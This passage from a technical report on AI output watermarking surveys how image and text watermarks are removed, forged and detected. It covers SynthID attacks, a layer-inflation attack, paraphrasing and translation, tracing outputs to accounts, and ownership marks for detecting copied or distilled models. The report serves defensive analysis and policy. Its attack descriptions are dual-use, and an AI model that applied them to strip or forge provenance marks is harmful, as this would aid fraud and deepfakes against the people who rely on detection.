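| Green list that never changes | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| Scheme that changes only the source of randomness | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

The quality loss was small, but the comparison covered only texts where the attack had succeeded, so it doesn't show how often removal ruined a text. The same general approach removed image watermarks, including Stable Signature, with minor loss of quality.

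A defender could argue that attackers can't judge quality. Most people can tell whether a phishing email is convincing, but fewer can tell whether a small change has spoiled a specialist legal opinion. Zhang and colleagues reply that checking an answer is usually easier than writing it, so a model that can write the opinion can probably also rate it. An attacker who used the provider's own model to rate each edit would leave a long series of near-identical requests in the provider's log, which abuse detection might notice. But the attacker could instead use a separate model on their own computer, and such models are getting better.

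The assumption about small changes is less plausible for some content. A computer program may stop working after almost any single change, so a series of small changes can't lead from one good version to another. But such content also leaves little room for a watermark.

Even where the theorem applies, removing a watermark could take many changes, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their method may not be the most efficient against any particular scheme. The result rules out a guarantee against every capable attacker, but a provider can still claim that its mark survives specified edits and support the claim with tests.

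### A limit on damage to the hidden code

Some watermarks hide a string of symbols, like the 48 bits of Stable Signature. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, worked out how much damage such a string can suffer before detection becomes impossible. If each symbol has q possible values and the damage affects each one independently, the limit is:

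α = 1 − 1/q

For bits, q is 2 and the limit is 50%. If someone replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss, only about half the bits change, but the new string has no connection to the old one. A detector that still flagged it would also have to flag random strings. With four possible symbols, a random replacement matches the old symbol a quarter of the time, so the limit is 75%.

Accepting more false positives lets a detector catch more marks damaged beyond the limit, but only because it flags more strings of every kind. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all random strings would catch about half of these marks, no better than tossing a coin. Francati and colleagues constructed codes that work at any level of damage below the limit, so no tighter bound is possible in this model.

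The limit applies to the hidden symbols, which don't correspond neatly to pixels or words. A barely visible edit can damage most of the code in one scheme and very little in another. Francati and colleagues tested an image watermark published by Gunn, Zhao and Song and found that one ordinary crop and resize changed about half the hidden bits and consistently erased the mark, while the picture still looked intact. Ordinary processing can therefore remove that watermark without a determined attacker. The result doesn't carry over to watermarks whose developers trained the decoder on cropped pictures, which may lose far fewer bits.

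### Rewriting, translating and mixing text

Text watermarks are weakest when someone replaces most of the words. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce its text detector's confidence. *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated* (Montti, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also explained how people can defeat Claude's watermark. These admissions are useful because companies have little reason to exaggerate their own products' weaknesses, but a buyer would still need detection rates after each kind of change. Translation also complicates attribution, because text translated by a second provider's watermarked model may lose the first company's mark and gain the second's.

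Mixing generated text with human writing weakens the evidence even when nobody changes a marked word. Suppose a 1,000-token report contains a 200-token passage from the green-list example. The passage alone has a z-score of 4.24, but the whole report scores about 1.9, which about 1 in 35 unmarked reports would reach. A detector could find the passage by testing every 200-token stretch separately, but those 801 tests could raise the document's false positive rate from about 0.001% to as much as 0.9%.

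Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, suggests that the strength of Claude's watermark might indicate how much of a text Claude wrote. This could work for unedited text, but if someone may have edited the text, a weak watermark could mean that Claude wrote only a few sentences or that it wrote everything and someone then reworded it.

How a detector combines its evidence also affects robustness. SynthID-Text can use a mean score, which gives every tournament round equal weight, or a Bayesian score, whose weights for each round are learned from examples. Omidi, Dong and Wang proved in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that the mean score becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. Their attack exploited this without access to the system's internals and completely defeated SynthID-Text's detection.

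The weakness arises because later rounds provide less evidence. Suppose ten rounds each raise a token's average score from 0.50 to 0.55 and another twenty have no effect. The average over all thirty is only 0.517, and the extra rounds still add random noise. The detector then needs three times as many tokens to reach the same confidence as it would using only the first ten rounds. A Bayesian score should suffer less because it can give the uninformative rounds little weight. Anyone reporting a test of SynthID-Text therefore needs to state the scoring rule and the number of rounds.

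Researchers disagree about whether text or images are easier to protect. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that images are easier because they contain plenty of detail that people can't see, whereas a reader notices any change to a sentence. Francati and colleagues think images are especially fragile, because an image can lose its watermark without visible harm, while removing one from text usually takes extensive edits that alter the content. Both observations can be true, since a language model can now make those edits in seconds and a fraudster rarely cares about keeping the original wording.

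### Removing marks from images

SynthID's image watermark survived everyday handling in a public case in July 2026. A fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely, and the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it across several platforms. One case can't establish how often SynthID catches fakes, but this one involved realistic conditions that a laboratory test might have missed.

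Deliberate attacks have been more successful. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes an attack that distorts unusual patterns in an image's frequencies. It worked more than half the time on several systems, including SynthID and Stable Signature. The university's earlier announcement, *Watermarks cannot deter deepfakes* (2025), claimed that any AI image watermark can be removed. A success rate somewhat above 50% is serious, especially since the attacker needed no knowledge of the watermark's design, but on its own it doesn't show that every watermark can be removed.

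In April 2026 a software developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID and to be able to remove its watermark from images or add it to others. Google told The Verge that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks" (Weatherbed, 2026, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*). Weatherbed had not tried the tool, but concluded that SynthID did not appear to have been broken in a way that unskilled people could exploit. Aloshdenny conceded that he had only confused the detector and could not delete the watermark entirely.

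If Google's current detector misses a picture, the person who posts it has got what they wanted, even if some of the watermark remains. But a better detector might later find the partial mark in pictures that the current one misses. Settling the dispute would take an independent test on a large set of pictures, with a fixed false positive rate and a limit on quality loss.

Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) judged SynthID's robustness more favourably in July, though it concluded that the watermark doesn't solve AI misinformation. Google's tools had made more than 100 billion images and videos by then, but many others come from generators that don't use SynthID, and even a perfectly robust watermark couldn't help identify those.

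Defenders have been improving their methods too. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the AUC fell below 0.1, whereas a clean removal should bring it to about 0.5. The attack had overshot and pushed the hidden pattern towards its opposite, so the attacked pictures scored lower than pictures that never had a mark. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a detector that looks for unusual scores in either direction. They also varied the mark's position and timing with the content of each picture, which makes the pattern harder to learn from examples.

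The defence held up better than earlier watermarks against three removal attacks and three forgery attacks. But the tests assumed an attacker who did not know how the new scheme worked and had only one try. A determined adversary may learn the design from the published paper and adapt to it, so these tests were more demanding than casual editing but less demanding than the hardest level of testing.

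### Forgery and the trade-off with robustness

Forgery, also called spoofing, means placing a provider's watermark on content that its model did not make. Someone might forge a watermark on a genuine photograph of police violence so that people dismiss it as AI-generated, or on an offensive picture to embarrass the provider. A watermark is weaker evidence of where content came from if others could have forged it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an attacker with a single leaked watermarked image could make ordinary images pass as watermarked so reliably that the AUC was close to 1.

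*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that robustness and resistance to forgery conflict whenever a detector relies on one score and one threshold, because removal lowers the score and forgery raises it. For example, if a genuine AI picture with a 48-bit mark still matches 38 bits after heavy editing and a crude forgery matches 39, any threshold that accepts the genuine picture also accepts the forgery.

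Someone can misuse a robust watermark more simply, without forging it, by making an edit that changes the meaning but leaves the mark detectable. Suppose a model writes a 200-token security notice that includes "do not send us your password", and someone deletes "not". In the green-list example, the z-score would fall from 4.24 to about 4.04 at worst, so the text would still pass a threshold of 4. The detector would correctly attribute most of the words to the model, but the notice would now give the opposite advice. Someone can also replace a face in a watermarked picture and leave the mark readable in the rest of it.

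Signed metadata reveals any change to the file but is much easier to lose than a watermark. A provider that uses both can treat a valid signature as evidence that the file is unchanged. If the watermark survives without a signature, the provider can treat it only as evidence that its model was involved at some stage.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by using more than one number. Their system estimates a picture's starting noise and checks which way it differs from the expected noise, since removal and forgery push it in opposite directions. It also looks for unusual areas, which can show where someone has altered the picture. Across 12 attacks, it verified ownership correctly 98.43% of the time on average. The best results were 99% under removal and 96.3% under forgery.

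This is promising evidence that the trade-off depends partly on how detectors score pictures. But average accuracy combines missed marks and false alarms, so a platform would still need to know what share of marked pictures the detector catches at the false positive rate the platform uses. The system also gives each user a private key and lets the provider trace who made a picture. The European Commission advises against processing information about the creator to mark content, so a provider could not use the design as is to comply with Article 50.

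### Traces that removal leaves behind

Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary, but signs of the removal may still attract suspicion. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore add a third condition for a successful attack. The watermark detector must fail to find the watermark, the picture must stay close to the original, and a separate detector must also find no trace of the removal.

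They tested six removal methods of four broad kinds, including some that rebuild the picture with another model. For each method, they trained a detector to distinguish that method's output from clean pictures. At a target false positive rate of 1%, each detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures, and a single detector for all six caught 97.62%. In a separate test of five methods, only one of 750 pictures met all three conditions.

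To rule out easier explanations, the researchers standardised file formats, removed differences in metadata and applied ordinary edits such as compression and blurring to the clean pictures as well. They also found that further changes to the output of one method could fool an existing trace detector on 99.97% of pictures. A newly trained detector still separated those altered pictures from clean ones perfectly, so evading one detector isn't evidence that no trace remains.

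Still, each detector was trained on examples from the method it was meant to detect. The results don't show that a detector would work on a new method, and a real investigator may not know which method an attacker used. Goonatilake and Ateniese also proved that, under idealised assumptions, an attacker could leave no trace by keeping the main content of a picture and replacing the remaining detail with detail drawn from the right distribution of clean pictures. Nobody has yet shown a practical method that does this reliably.

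If few pictures have had a watermark removed, a platform that screened every picture at a 1% false positive rate would mostly flag pictures that hadn't. Trace detectors are more useful to an investigator who already has reasons to suspect a particular picture. Even a correct flag shows only that someone processed the picture in a certain way. It doesn't identify the provider whose watermark was removed, so the investigator still wouldn't know which provider's logs to search.

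### Capable attackers and careless users

Urs Hengartner and other researchers at Waterloo conclude that watermarks are no defence against deepfakes. The case for this is strong when the attacker is a state group or a professional fraud network, because these groups can test their methods beforehand and need to succeed only on the content they publish. Attackers may also need less skill over time, because one capable person can put a method into software that many others use.

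Watermarks may do harm if people trust unmarked content too much. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns of false confidence in content that appears genuine. A newspaper that expects fake pictures to be marked might check an unmarked one less carefully, which would help attackers who had removed the watermark. Checking services can reduce this risk by reporting "no watermark found" and never "genuine".

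The argument for watermarking is that many people don't try to remove the watermark. Whoever made the McConnell picture either didn't know about the watermark or didn't bother to attack it. Despite their impossibility result, Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks can make misinformation and cheating more expensive or inconvenient, and can help keep AI-generated content out of training data. Aloshdenny similarly said SynthID is meant to "raise the cost of misuse high enough that most people don't bother".

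These conclusions are compatible, and the practical question is how much harm each group causes. If 90 of 100 fake pictures still had their watermarks and the detector caught 95% of those, it would expose about 86 fakes. That would save fact-checkers a lot of work, but the other 14 might include the most carefully planned and damaging ones.

Nobody has good figures for that split. Fact-checkers could estimate it by collecting fakes they exposed in other ways, such as by finding the original photograph, and counting how many of those made with watermarking generators still carry a mark. They would have to leave out fakes they found through the watermark, since all of those still carry a mark and would inflate the survival rate.

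## Tracing a harmful output to a model and an account

Investigators trace a harmful output by working backwards from the published content to the model that made it, and then to the account used to request it. Suppose a photograph of a flooded children's ward appears on social media with a 180-word appeal for donations. The ward doesn't exist, and the appeal gives a real charity's name but a fraudster's bank details. The charity reports the post to the police.

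The investigator should first save the post's address, the time and the original image file, and compute the file's hash. A screenshot would lose any signed metadata, and the fraudster may delete the post within hours.

Each later step can confirm a link, run without confirming one (a negative result), or not run because there was nothing to check or no way to check it (a missing result).

| Step | Positive | Negative | Missing |
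|---|---|---|---|
| Read the signed metadata | A named signer vouched for this exact file | The signature fails, so the record is unreliable | The file has no record, like most files |
| Run the watermark detectors | The provider's model was probably involved | The model wasn't involved, or the mark was absent or too damaged to detect | The model has no watermark, or the investigator has no access to the detector |
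| Search the provider's past outputs | The store holds a close match | Nothing in the searched period is close enough | The provider kept no store, or has deleted it |
| Look up the account | The log links the output to an account | The surviving log has no such request | The log has expired |
| Request the account's details | The provider discloses them | The provider or a court rejects the request | The provider holds no useful details |

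### Checking the image and the text

In this case the platform removed the metadata when the fraudster uploaded the image, so the investigator checks for a watermark next. Anyone can check images and audio on OpenAI's verification site, for example. Suppose one provider's detector finds its mark in the image. OpenAI explains that a match on its site means only that one of its tools probably processed the content, so a real photograph edited with AI could produce the same result.

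The appeal is harder to check. It is about 240 tokens long, barely enough for the EU's code to require a watermark. When OpenAI tested its text watermark in the EU's 24 official languages, the detector caught 69% of marked texts in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian, at a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI could raise the weaker rates by strengthening the mark.

Access is another obstacle, because OpenAI currently accepts applications for its text detector only from research, academic and similar institutions, and the police don't obviously qualify. Suppose they get the appeal checked anyway and the detector finds nothing.

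The investigator now has a probable source for the image but doesn't know who generated it. The watermarks that OpenAI and Anthropic use contain no information about the user, so only the provider's records can lead to an account.

### Searching for near matches

The provider can search for the image in a store of content fingerprints. A simple fingerprinting program shrinks each image to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. Re-saving the image changes few of these 64 bits, so the search might accept any stored fingerprint that differs in at most ten bits.

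If the bits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would come that close about once in 100 million comparisons, so searching a billion stored pictures would produce about ten accidental matches. Real pictures often have similar layouts, which makes accidental matches more common, so a person should compare the candidates with the image.

The equivalent for text is retrieval, or searching a store of past outputs for near matches. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, compared each suspect text with every stored output and flagged it if its similarity to the closest one exceeded a threshold. Their best method was BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight.

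To test retrieval, researchers built a model that rewrites whole paragraphs. Its heaviest rewriting cut the detection rate for a green-list watermark from 100% to 55.8% on one model's answers, while retrieval still found 97.8% of them. In stores of 15 million texts, retrieval found 97.3% of rewritten passages based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia. All these results are at a false positive rate of 1%.

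Retrieval can still find paraphrased text because a rewrite that keeps the meaning usually keeps many of the distinctive words too. The fraudster can reword the appeal but still needs the charity's name, the flood and the request for money. Repeated rewriting is better at evading retrieval. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds can reduce retrieval's accuracy by 75%, though it is unclear whether the resulting texts still mean the same thing. Retrieval also needs enough text. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, it found fewer than a quarter of rewritten passages when given 20 tokens, but results improved with more text and began to level off at about 50 tokens.

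These tests counted a success whenever the closest stored text passed the threshold, even if it wasn't the true source. That is enough to decide whether a model wrote something, but a wrong match could lead the police to the wrong account. If 300 people asked the model for flood appeals that week, the closest match might belong to an honest charity worker. The provider should examine the next-closest matches too. Limiting the search to the days before the post appeared, as Krishna and colleagues suggest for other cases, would also remove many false candidates.

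A model can also reproduce a famous text from its training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, so finding a text in the store doesn't mean the model composed it. Krishna and colleagues recommend searching the training data as well to catch such cases.

Retrieval takes fairly little storage and computing time. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's replies would take up 5 TB and that a laptop could search them in 130 seconds. Traffic has grown since then, but a provider can split the search among many computers.

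The loss of privacy is harder to reduce, because the provider has to keep everyone's outputs to trace a few. A public search service would also raise Aaronson's concern that a match could reveal how someone else had used the model. To limit this risk, Krishna and colleagues suggest admitting only trusted users, limiting the number of searches, and answering only yes or no. In a police case, the provider can run the search itself without showing the stored outputs to anyone else.

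WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) points out that the EU's code makes such stores optional and gives little detail on how they should work.

### Reaching the account and preserving the record

Suppose the fingerprint search finds a stored image that clearly matches, and the image's entry points to an account in the audit log. In the same session, the user asked for a donation appeal, and the model's reply matches the published text except for a few reworded sentences. The log therefore links the text to the same account, even though the watermark check failed.

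If the user had reached the model through another company's app, the police might also have to ask the app's maker for its records.

The provider should immediately suspend deletion of the image, the conversation and the account's login and payment records. A court order could come too late if the provider deletes ordinary traffic after 30 days. It should also preserve the results of the search, including the rejected candidates, so that someone else can check why it chose this account. Preserving these records doesn't oblige the provider to hand them all over.

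If the search finds nothing, the provider should tell the police which products and dates it searched. The lack of a match is some evidence that the image came from somewhere else, but not if the provider had already deleted that month's records.

### Answering a lawful request

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act governs police access to emails and other stored messages. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under this law, and that the police therefore need a warrant to obtain them. OpenAI's policy is also to require a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing what users have written.

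In a trace, police have an output and want to know who produced it, whereas they usually request the records of a suspect they have already identified. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses one example, the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data. In chats with an undercover agent, the administrator of several child abuse websites had described his use of ChatGPT and shared prompts and replies. The warrant asked OpenAI for information about the person who had entered those prompts, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet.

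Pfefferkorn considers this warrant suitably narrow, since it relied on specific prompts and long, specific replies that were very unlikely to match anyone else's. She worries that later warrants could cover everyone who typed a certain phrase. In the flood case, the police can reasonably ask which account generated the image, but a request for every account that had asked for a flooded hospital would also expose novelists, journalists and aid workers.

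Under OpenAI's policy, requests must identify the account unambiguously, but Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply this when a prompt matches several accounts. The courts haven't settled the limits either. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered a warrant for the location records of phones near a robbery. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the court ruled that obtaining such records is a search, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted years of litigation over how it would apply to AI.

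### How much a match proves

The strength of a watermark match depends on the detector's error rates and on how likely the provider's involvement was beforehand. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after a match = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Suppose the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. A match multiplies the odds that the image came from the provider's model by 0.9 / 0.0001, or 9,000. If about 1 in 100 images like this one come from that model, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and a match raises them to about 91 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 come from it, as might be true when a platform scans ordinary holiday photographs, a match raises the odds only to about even.

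Forgery can weaken the evidence much further. Suppose an item the model didn't make has a 1% chance of carrying a forged mark that the detector accepts. The chance of a false match is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.01%, and the multiplier falls to about 89.

| Starting odds | After a match | After a match, if 1% of innocent items carry a forged mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 91 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
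| 1 to 9,999 | 0.9 to 1 | 1 to 112 |

Making the detector more precise would hardly help. Even with a false positive rate of one in a million, the multiplier would rise only from 89 to 90, because almost all the false matches would come from forgery. Assuming one forged mark in a hundred is probably far too pessimistic for holiday photographs, but it might not be for pictures that someone wants to discredit. A match in the provider's store helps here because forging a watermark doesn't add the picture to the store.

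A negative result multiplies the odds by the share of real cases the detector misses, divided by the share of innocent items it correctly clears. For this detector, this cuts the odds to about a tenth. If the fraudster had cropped the image so heavily that the detector caught only 30% of such images, a negative result would reduce the odds by only 30%. A missing result normally leaves the odds unchanged.

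OpenAI's figures for text imply that a match multiplies the odds of the model's involvement by 69 in Spanish and by 42 in Romanian. The failed check on the appeal would multiply them by 0.31 in Spanish and 0.58 in Romanian, so it would be weak evidence against involvement in either language.

These odds concern only whether the provider's model was involved. Even if it was, the account's owner may not have committed the fraud, because a thief may have used the account or someone may have copied an image that the owner made for another purpose. The police would still need other evidence, such as proof of who controls the bank account named in the appeal.

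### Marks that carry a user number

A watermark could identify the account directly. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users*, argue that recognising spam as AI-generated may not stop the spammer, but tracing it to an account lets the provider cut off access or take legal action. The provider can embed a number that identifies the account in each output, or give each account its own watermarking key and test which key detects the watermark.

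*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tested nine text watermarks and three image watermarks with a separate key for each user. With 16 users, every method attributed at least 96% of outputs to the right user. The false positive rate was 1% per key, which would be too high for a large service. If a provider checked an unmarked text against a million such keys, about 10,000 would match by chance.

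Keeping the overall false positive rate at 1 in 10,000 would require a rate of about 1 in 10 billion for each of the million keys. In the earlier green-list example, where 65% of tokens are green, a text would need about 450 tokens on average to meet that threshold, compared with about 150 if there were only one key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) similarly describes a scheme that can recognise a short excerpt as AI-generated but needs a longer one to identify the user. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) found that recovering hidden numbers from text is still unreliable after the text has been edited.

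Supporters argue that a user number need not be very intrusive. *QuantileMark* (2026) notes that the number has no effect while the text stays private, and that in its design only the provider can read the number and link it to a person. A provider could trace an output years later from a list of numbers and accounts, without keeping anyone's conversations. But the number wouldn't show what the user had asked for, so the provider would have less evidence of whether the user intended fraud.

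The main objection is that the mark stays in people's text wherever they publish it. Aremu and colleagues warn that an authority given the keys for one investigation could keep identifying the same users' later writing. A log doesn't allow this, because it stays with the provider and covers only that service. The difference could be very serious for a dissident who publishes anonymously.

Outsiders may be able to identify users too. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 4,000 labelled outputs from each of 16 users, without any keys. It identified the right user for 73% of new texts and 91% of new images, but did little better than guessing when everyone shared a key. The researchers tested only one text scheme and one image scheme this way. Few people publish 4,000 labelled outputs, so the immediate danger is probably limited to prolific users.

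Changing keys regularly or sharing them among groups of users might reduce these risks, though Aremu and colleagues haven't tested either. For a general chatbot, a log seems the better choice, because it covers only the provider's own service and the provider can delete it. But some fraudsters will escape because the log expires before anyone traces them.

Even watermarks that identify only the model can reveal something about a person. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that anyone with an open detector could scan a person's public posts and learn which topics that person uses AI for. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, propose a watermark for measuring how much AI text a large collection contains while revealing little about any one text.

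Their software uses a secret key to label each complete reply green or red. It returns every green reply but only some of the red ones, and generates a new reply in place of each red one it rejects. At one privacy setting, it keeps 37% of red replies, and examining a single text can change the odds that it carries the mark by a factor of at most about 2.7. Across many texts, the surplus of green replies can still be used to estimate what share came from the model. In one test, the estimate was typically off by about four percentage points. A regulator could use this method to measure AI use across a website, but it couldn't help the police trace the flood appeal.

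## Recognising copied, resold and fine-tuned models

The provider could trace the flood appeal because it had the image and the account in its own records. Those records contain nothing about the fraud if the fraudster runs a downloaded model, and they lead to the key's owner if the fraudster buys access through a stolen key. A rival company can also train its own model on the provider's outputs and serve it from its own computers. The evidence then has to come from the copied model or from the traffic used to make it.

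### Watermarks inside open-weight models

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the usual text watermarks. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) therefore look for ways to change the weights so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text.

One method trains the model to imitate its own watermark. A teacher copy uses the green list, and the developer trains a student copy to match the teacher's marked probabilities:

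loss = average of KL(teacher's marked probabilities, student's probabilities)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are equal. If the green-list boost raises a word's probability from 50% to 88%, the student learns to give that word a probability of about 88% without the boost. The detector then counts green tokens as before.

GaussMark skips the training and adds small secret random numbers to some of the existing weights. To check a text, the detector works out how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely, and compares that direction with the secret numbers:

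z = (ε · g) / (σ × |g|)

Here ε is the list of secret numbers, σ is their standard deviation, and g is the direction. For unmarked text, z averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The detector has to run the model on every text it checks, which takes much more computation than counting green tokens.

People often change open models before using them. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely to save memory, pruning sets some of them to zero, and merging combines the weights of two models. Gloaguen and colleagues made such changes to a marked version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, then had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens after each change. These are the detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%:

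| Change to the model | Learned green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 75% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

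Quantisation and pruning do little damage to the watermark because both are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning does much more, and the watermark fades fastest in text on the subject of the new training. The maths rows therefore overstate how well the watermark survives, because the test passages were ordinary news text.

Training on more watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. With a small GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues raised the amount from 40 million tokens to 9 billion. This increased the detection rate after 2,500 steps of maths fine-tuning from 48% to 81%, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate after the same amount of fine-tuning on web text rose less, from 47% to 63%. Watermarking a large model this way would be expensive.

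Newer watermarks survive changes to a model better than older ones, but detection rates still fall substantially. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports detecting 43% of texts from a Llama 3 model after 300 steps of maths fine-tuning and 17% after 1,500, at a false positive rate of 1%. The best older methods detected 22% and 8%. In *MarkTune* (2025), detection fell from 96.4% to 75.4% after 8-bit quantisation and to 58.4% after merging in equal parts with another model, but the tests did not include full fine-tuning of the finished model.

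Merging a watermarked model with its unmarked original is a harsh test, because users don't have the original if the developer publishes only the marked version. They are more likely to merge two descendants of the marked model. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) finds that such a merge can restore some of the watermark that fine-tuning removed, if the mark was added with the paper's method. *OpenStamp* (2026) puts the mark in the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token scores, and reports better resistance to fine-tuning and paraphrasing than earlier methods. It leaves statistical guarantees for detection to future work, so an investigator would have to estimate the false positive rate from a large collection of unmarked text.

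Even a durable mark identifies only the model. A downloaded copy isn't tied to a user account, and anyone who has one can use it to generate harmful text that carries the mark. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore don't regard forgery as a fundamental problem for open models. The mark could still help platforms label AI text or help researchers learn which models spammers prefer.

### Proving that a model is a copy

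A company may suspect that a rival's product is the company's own model under another name. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) separates this problem from recognising generated text. A text watermark should show up in as many outputs as possible, while an ownership mark only has to show up when the owner tests for it.

The owner can write the mark into the parameters. In a method that Yusuke Uchida and colleagues published in 2017, the owner chooses a string of bits and a secret table of numbers, X, and trains the model so that its weights, w, reproduce the string:

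bit j = 1 if X_j1 w_1 + X_j2 w_2 + ... > 0, and otherwise 0

To test a suspect model, the owner applies the table to its weights and counts the matching bits. With 64 bits, an unrelated model would match 56 or more about once in 3.6 billion tries, if the bits behave like coin tosses.

That calculation assumes the owner chose the table before seeing the suspect's weights. A dishonest company could take anyone's model and work backwards to a table that produces the company's own name. The owner should therefore deposit a hash of the table and the string with an outsider before releasing the model, as with the hash chain of an audit log. The test also requires the suspect's weights, which a company that offers only an online service won't hand over voluntarily.

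Secret inputs let an owner test whether a suspect model was copied from theirs without access to its weights. The owner fine-tunes the original model on a few strange questions and answers, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same answers. *Watermarking Large Language Models and the Generated Content* (2024) describes a version that can identify different users of a model. If each licensed customer receives a copy with its own secret questions, the owner can trace a leaked copy to the customer it came from.

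Suppose an unrelated model would give each planted answer 1% of the time. If the suspect model gives four of the ten planted answers, the probability of at least that many by chance is about 1 in 500,000. The owner needs to check the 1% figure on many unrelated models, because an answer that seems strange to the owner may be common in some public dataset. A dishonest claimant could also collect odd answers from a rival's service and pretend to have planted them, so a dated deposit matters here too. Once the owner reveals the questions in court, other copiers can block them, so it makes sense to plant several sets and reveal one at a time.

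An unmarked model can still be recognisable from its behaviour. A tester gives the original and the suspect model the same inputs and compares their answers or, with access to the weights, their internal activations. A customer can use the same kind of comparison to check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises.

Even when a suspect model closely resembles the owner's, it is hard to show that the false-claim rate is low. If the suspect resembles the owner's model more than any of 99 unrelated models do, the result supports a false-claim rate of about 1 in 100. Supporting a rate of 1 in a million would take about a million unrelated models, and far fewer exist. Models may also resemble each other because their developers used the same public data or started from the same open-weight model.

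| Ownership mark | After fine-tuning | After merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the parameters | Survived in Uchida and colleagues' image classifiers | Lost in a 2024 test of language models by Tianshuo Cong and colleagues | Lost, because the student has its own weights |
| Secret inputs | Survived low-cost fine-tuning in Jiashu Xu and colleagues' 2024 tests | Survived in Cong and colleagues' test | Usually lost, unless the copier happens to ask the secret questions |
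| Natural behaviour | Internal resemblance survived in the 2024 tests of a method called REEF | Survived in the same tests | Internal resemblance is usually lost; answers may stay similar |

The last column is inferred from how distillation works, not measured. None of these marks provides good evidence against a company that has trained its own model on the answers of another company's model.

### A watermark that passes to the student

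Text watermarks can sometimes reveal that a model was trained on another model's output. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak trace of the watermark, an effect they called radioactivity. If the text carries a green-list watermark, the model trained on it chooses green tokens slightly more often. With access to the suspect model's weights, a tester could detect the trace even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The chance of such a strong result from a model that had not seen the text was below 1 in 100,000.

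The tester can have the suspect model generate new text, or feed it watermarked passages and record which token it predicts next. Each combination of preceding tokens and next token counts only once, and the tester must leave out tokens that the model could have copied from the passage.

A tester who collects enough text can detect even a faint trace. If 51% of tokens are green where chance would give 50%, the green-list test gives z = 0.02 × √T for T tokens, so reaching z = 4 takes 40,000 tokens. A phishing email is much shorter than that, but a tester can cheaply collect that much text from a public chatbot.

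A positive test shows that the suspect model learned from text with that provider's watermark, directly or through another model. It doesn't show that the developer obtained the text through fake accounts, because people post chatbot replies on websites and in public datasets, and any company that trains on the web will collect some of them. A provider could use a separate watermarking key for accounts it suspects of distillation. Finding traces of that key in the model would be much stronger evidence that the developer used those accounts, though someone else might still have published their outputs.

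Watermarking is weakest on low-entropy text, such as code. A copier can also reword the outputs before training on them, or ask the model only for grades, since a score out of ten is too short to carry a watermark.

### The distillation campaigns against Claude

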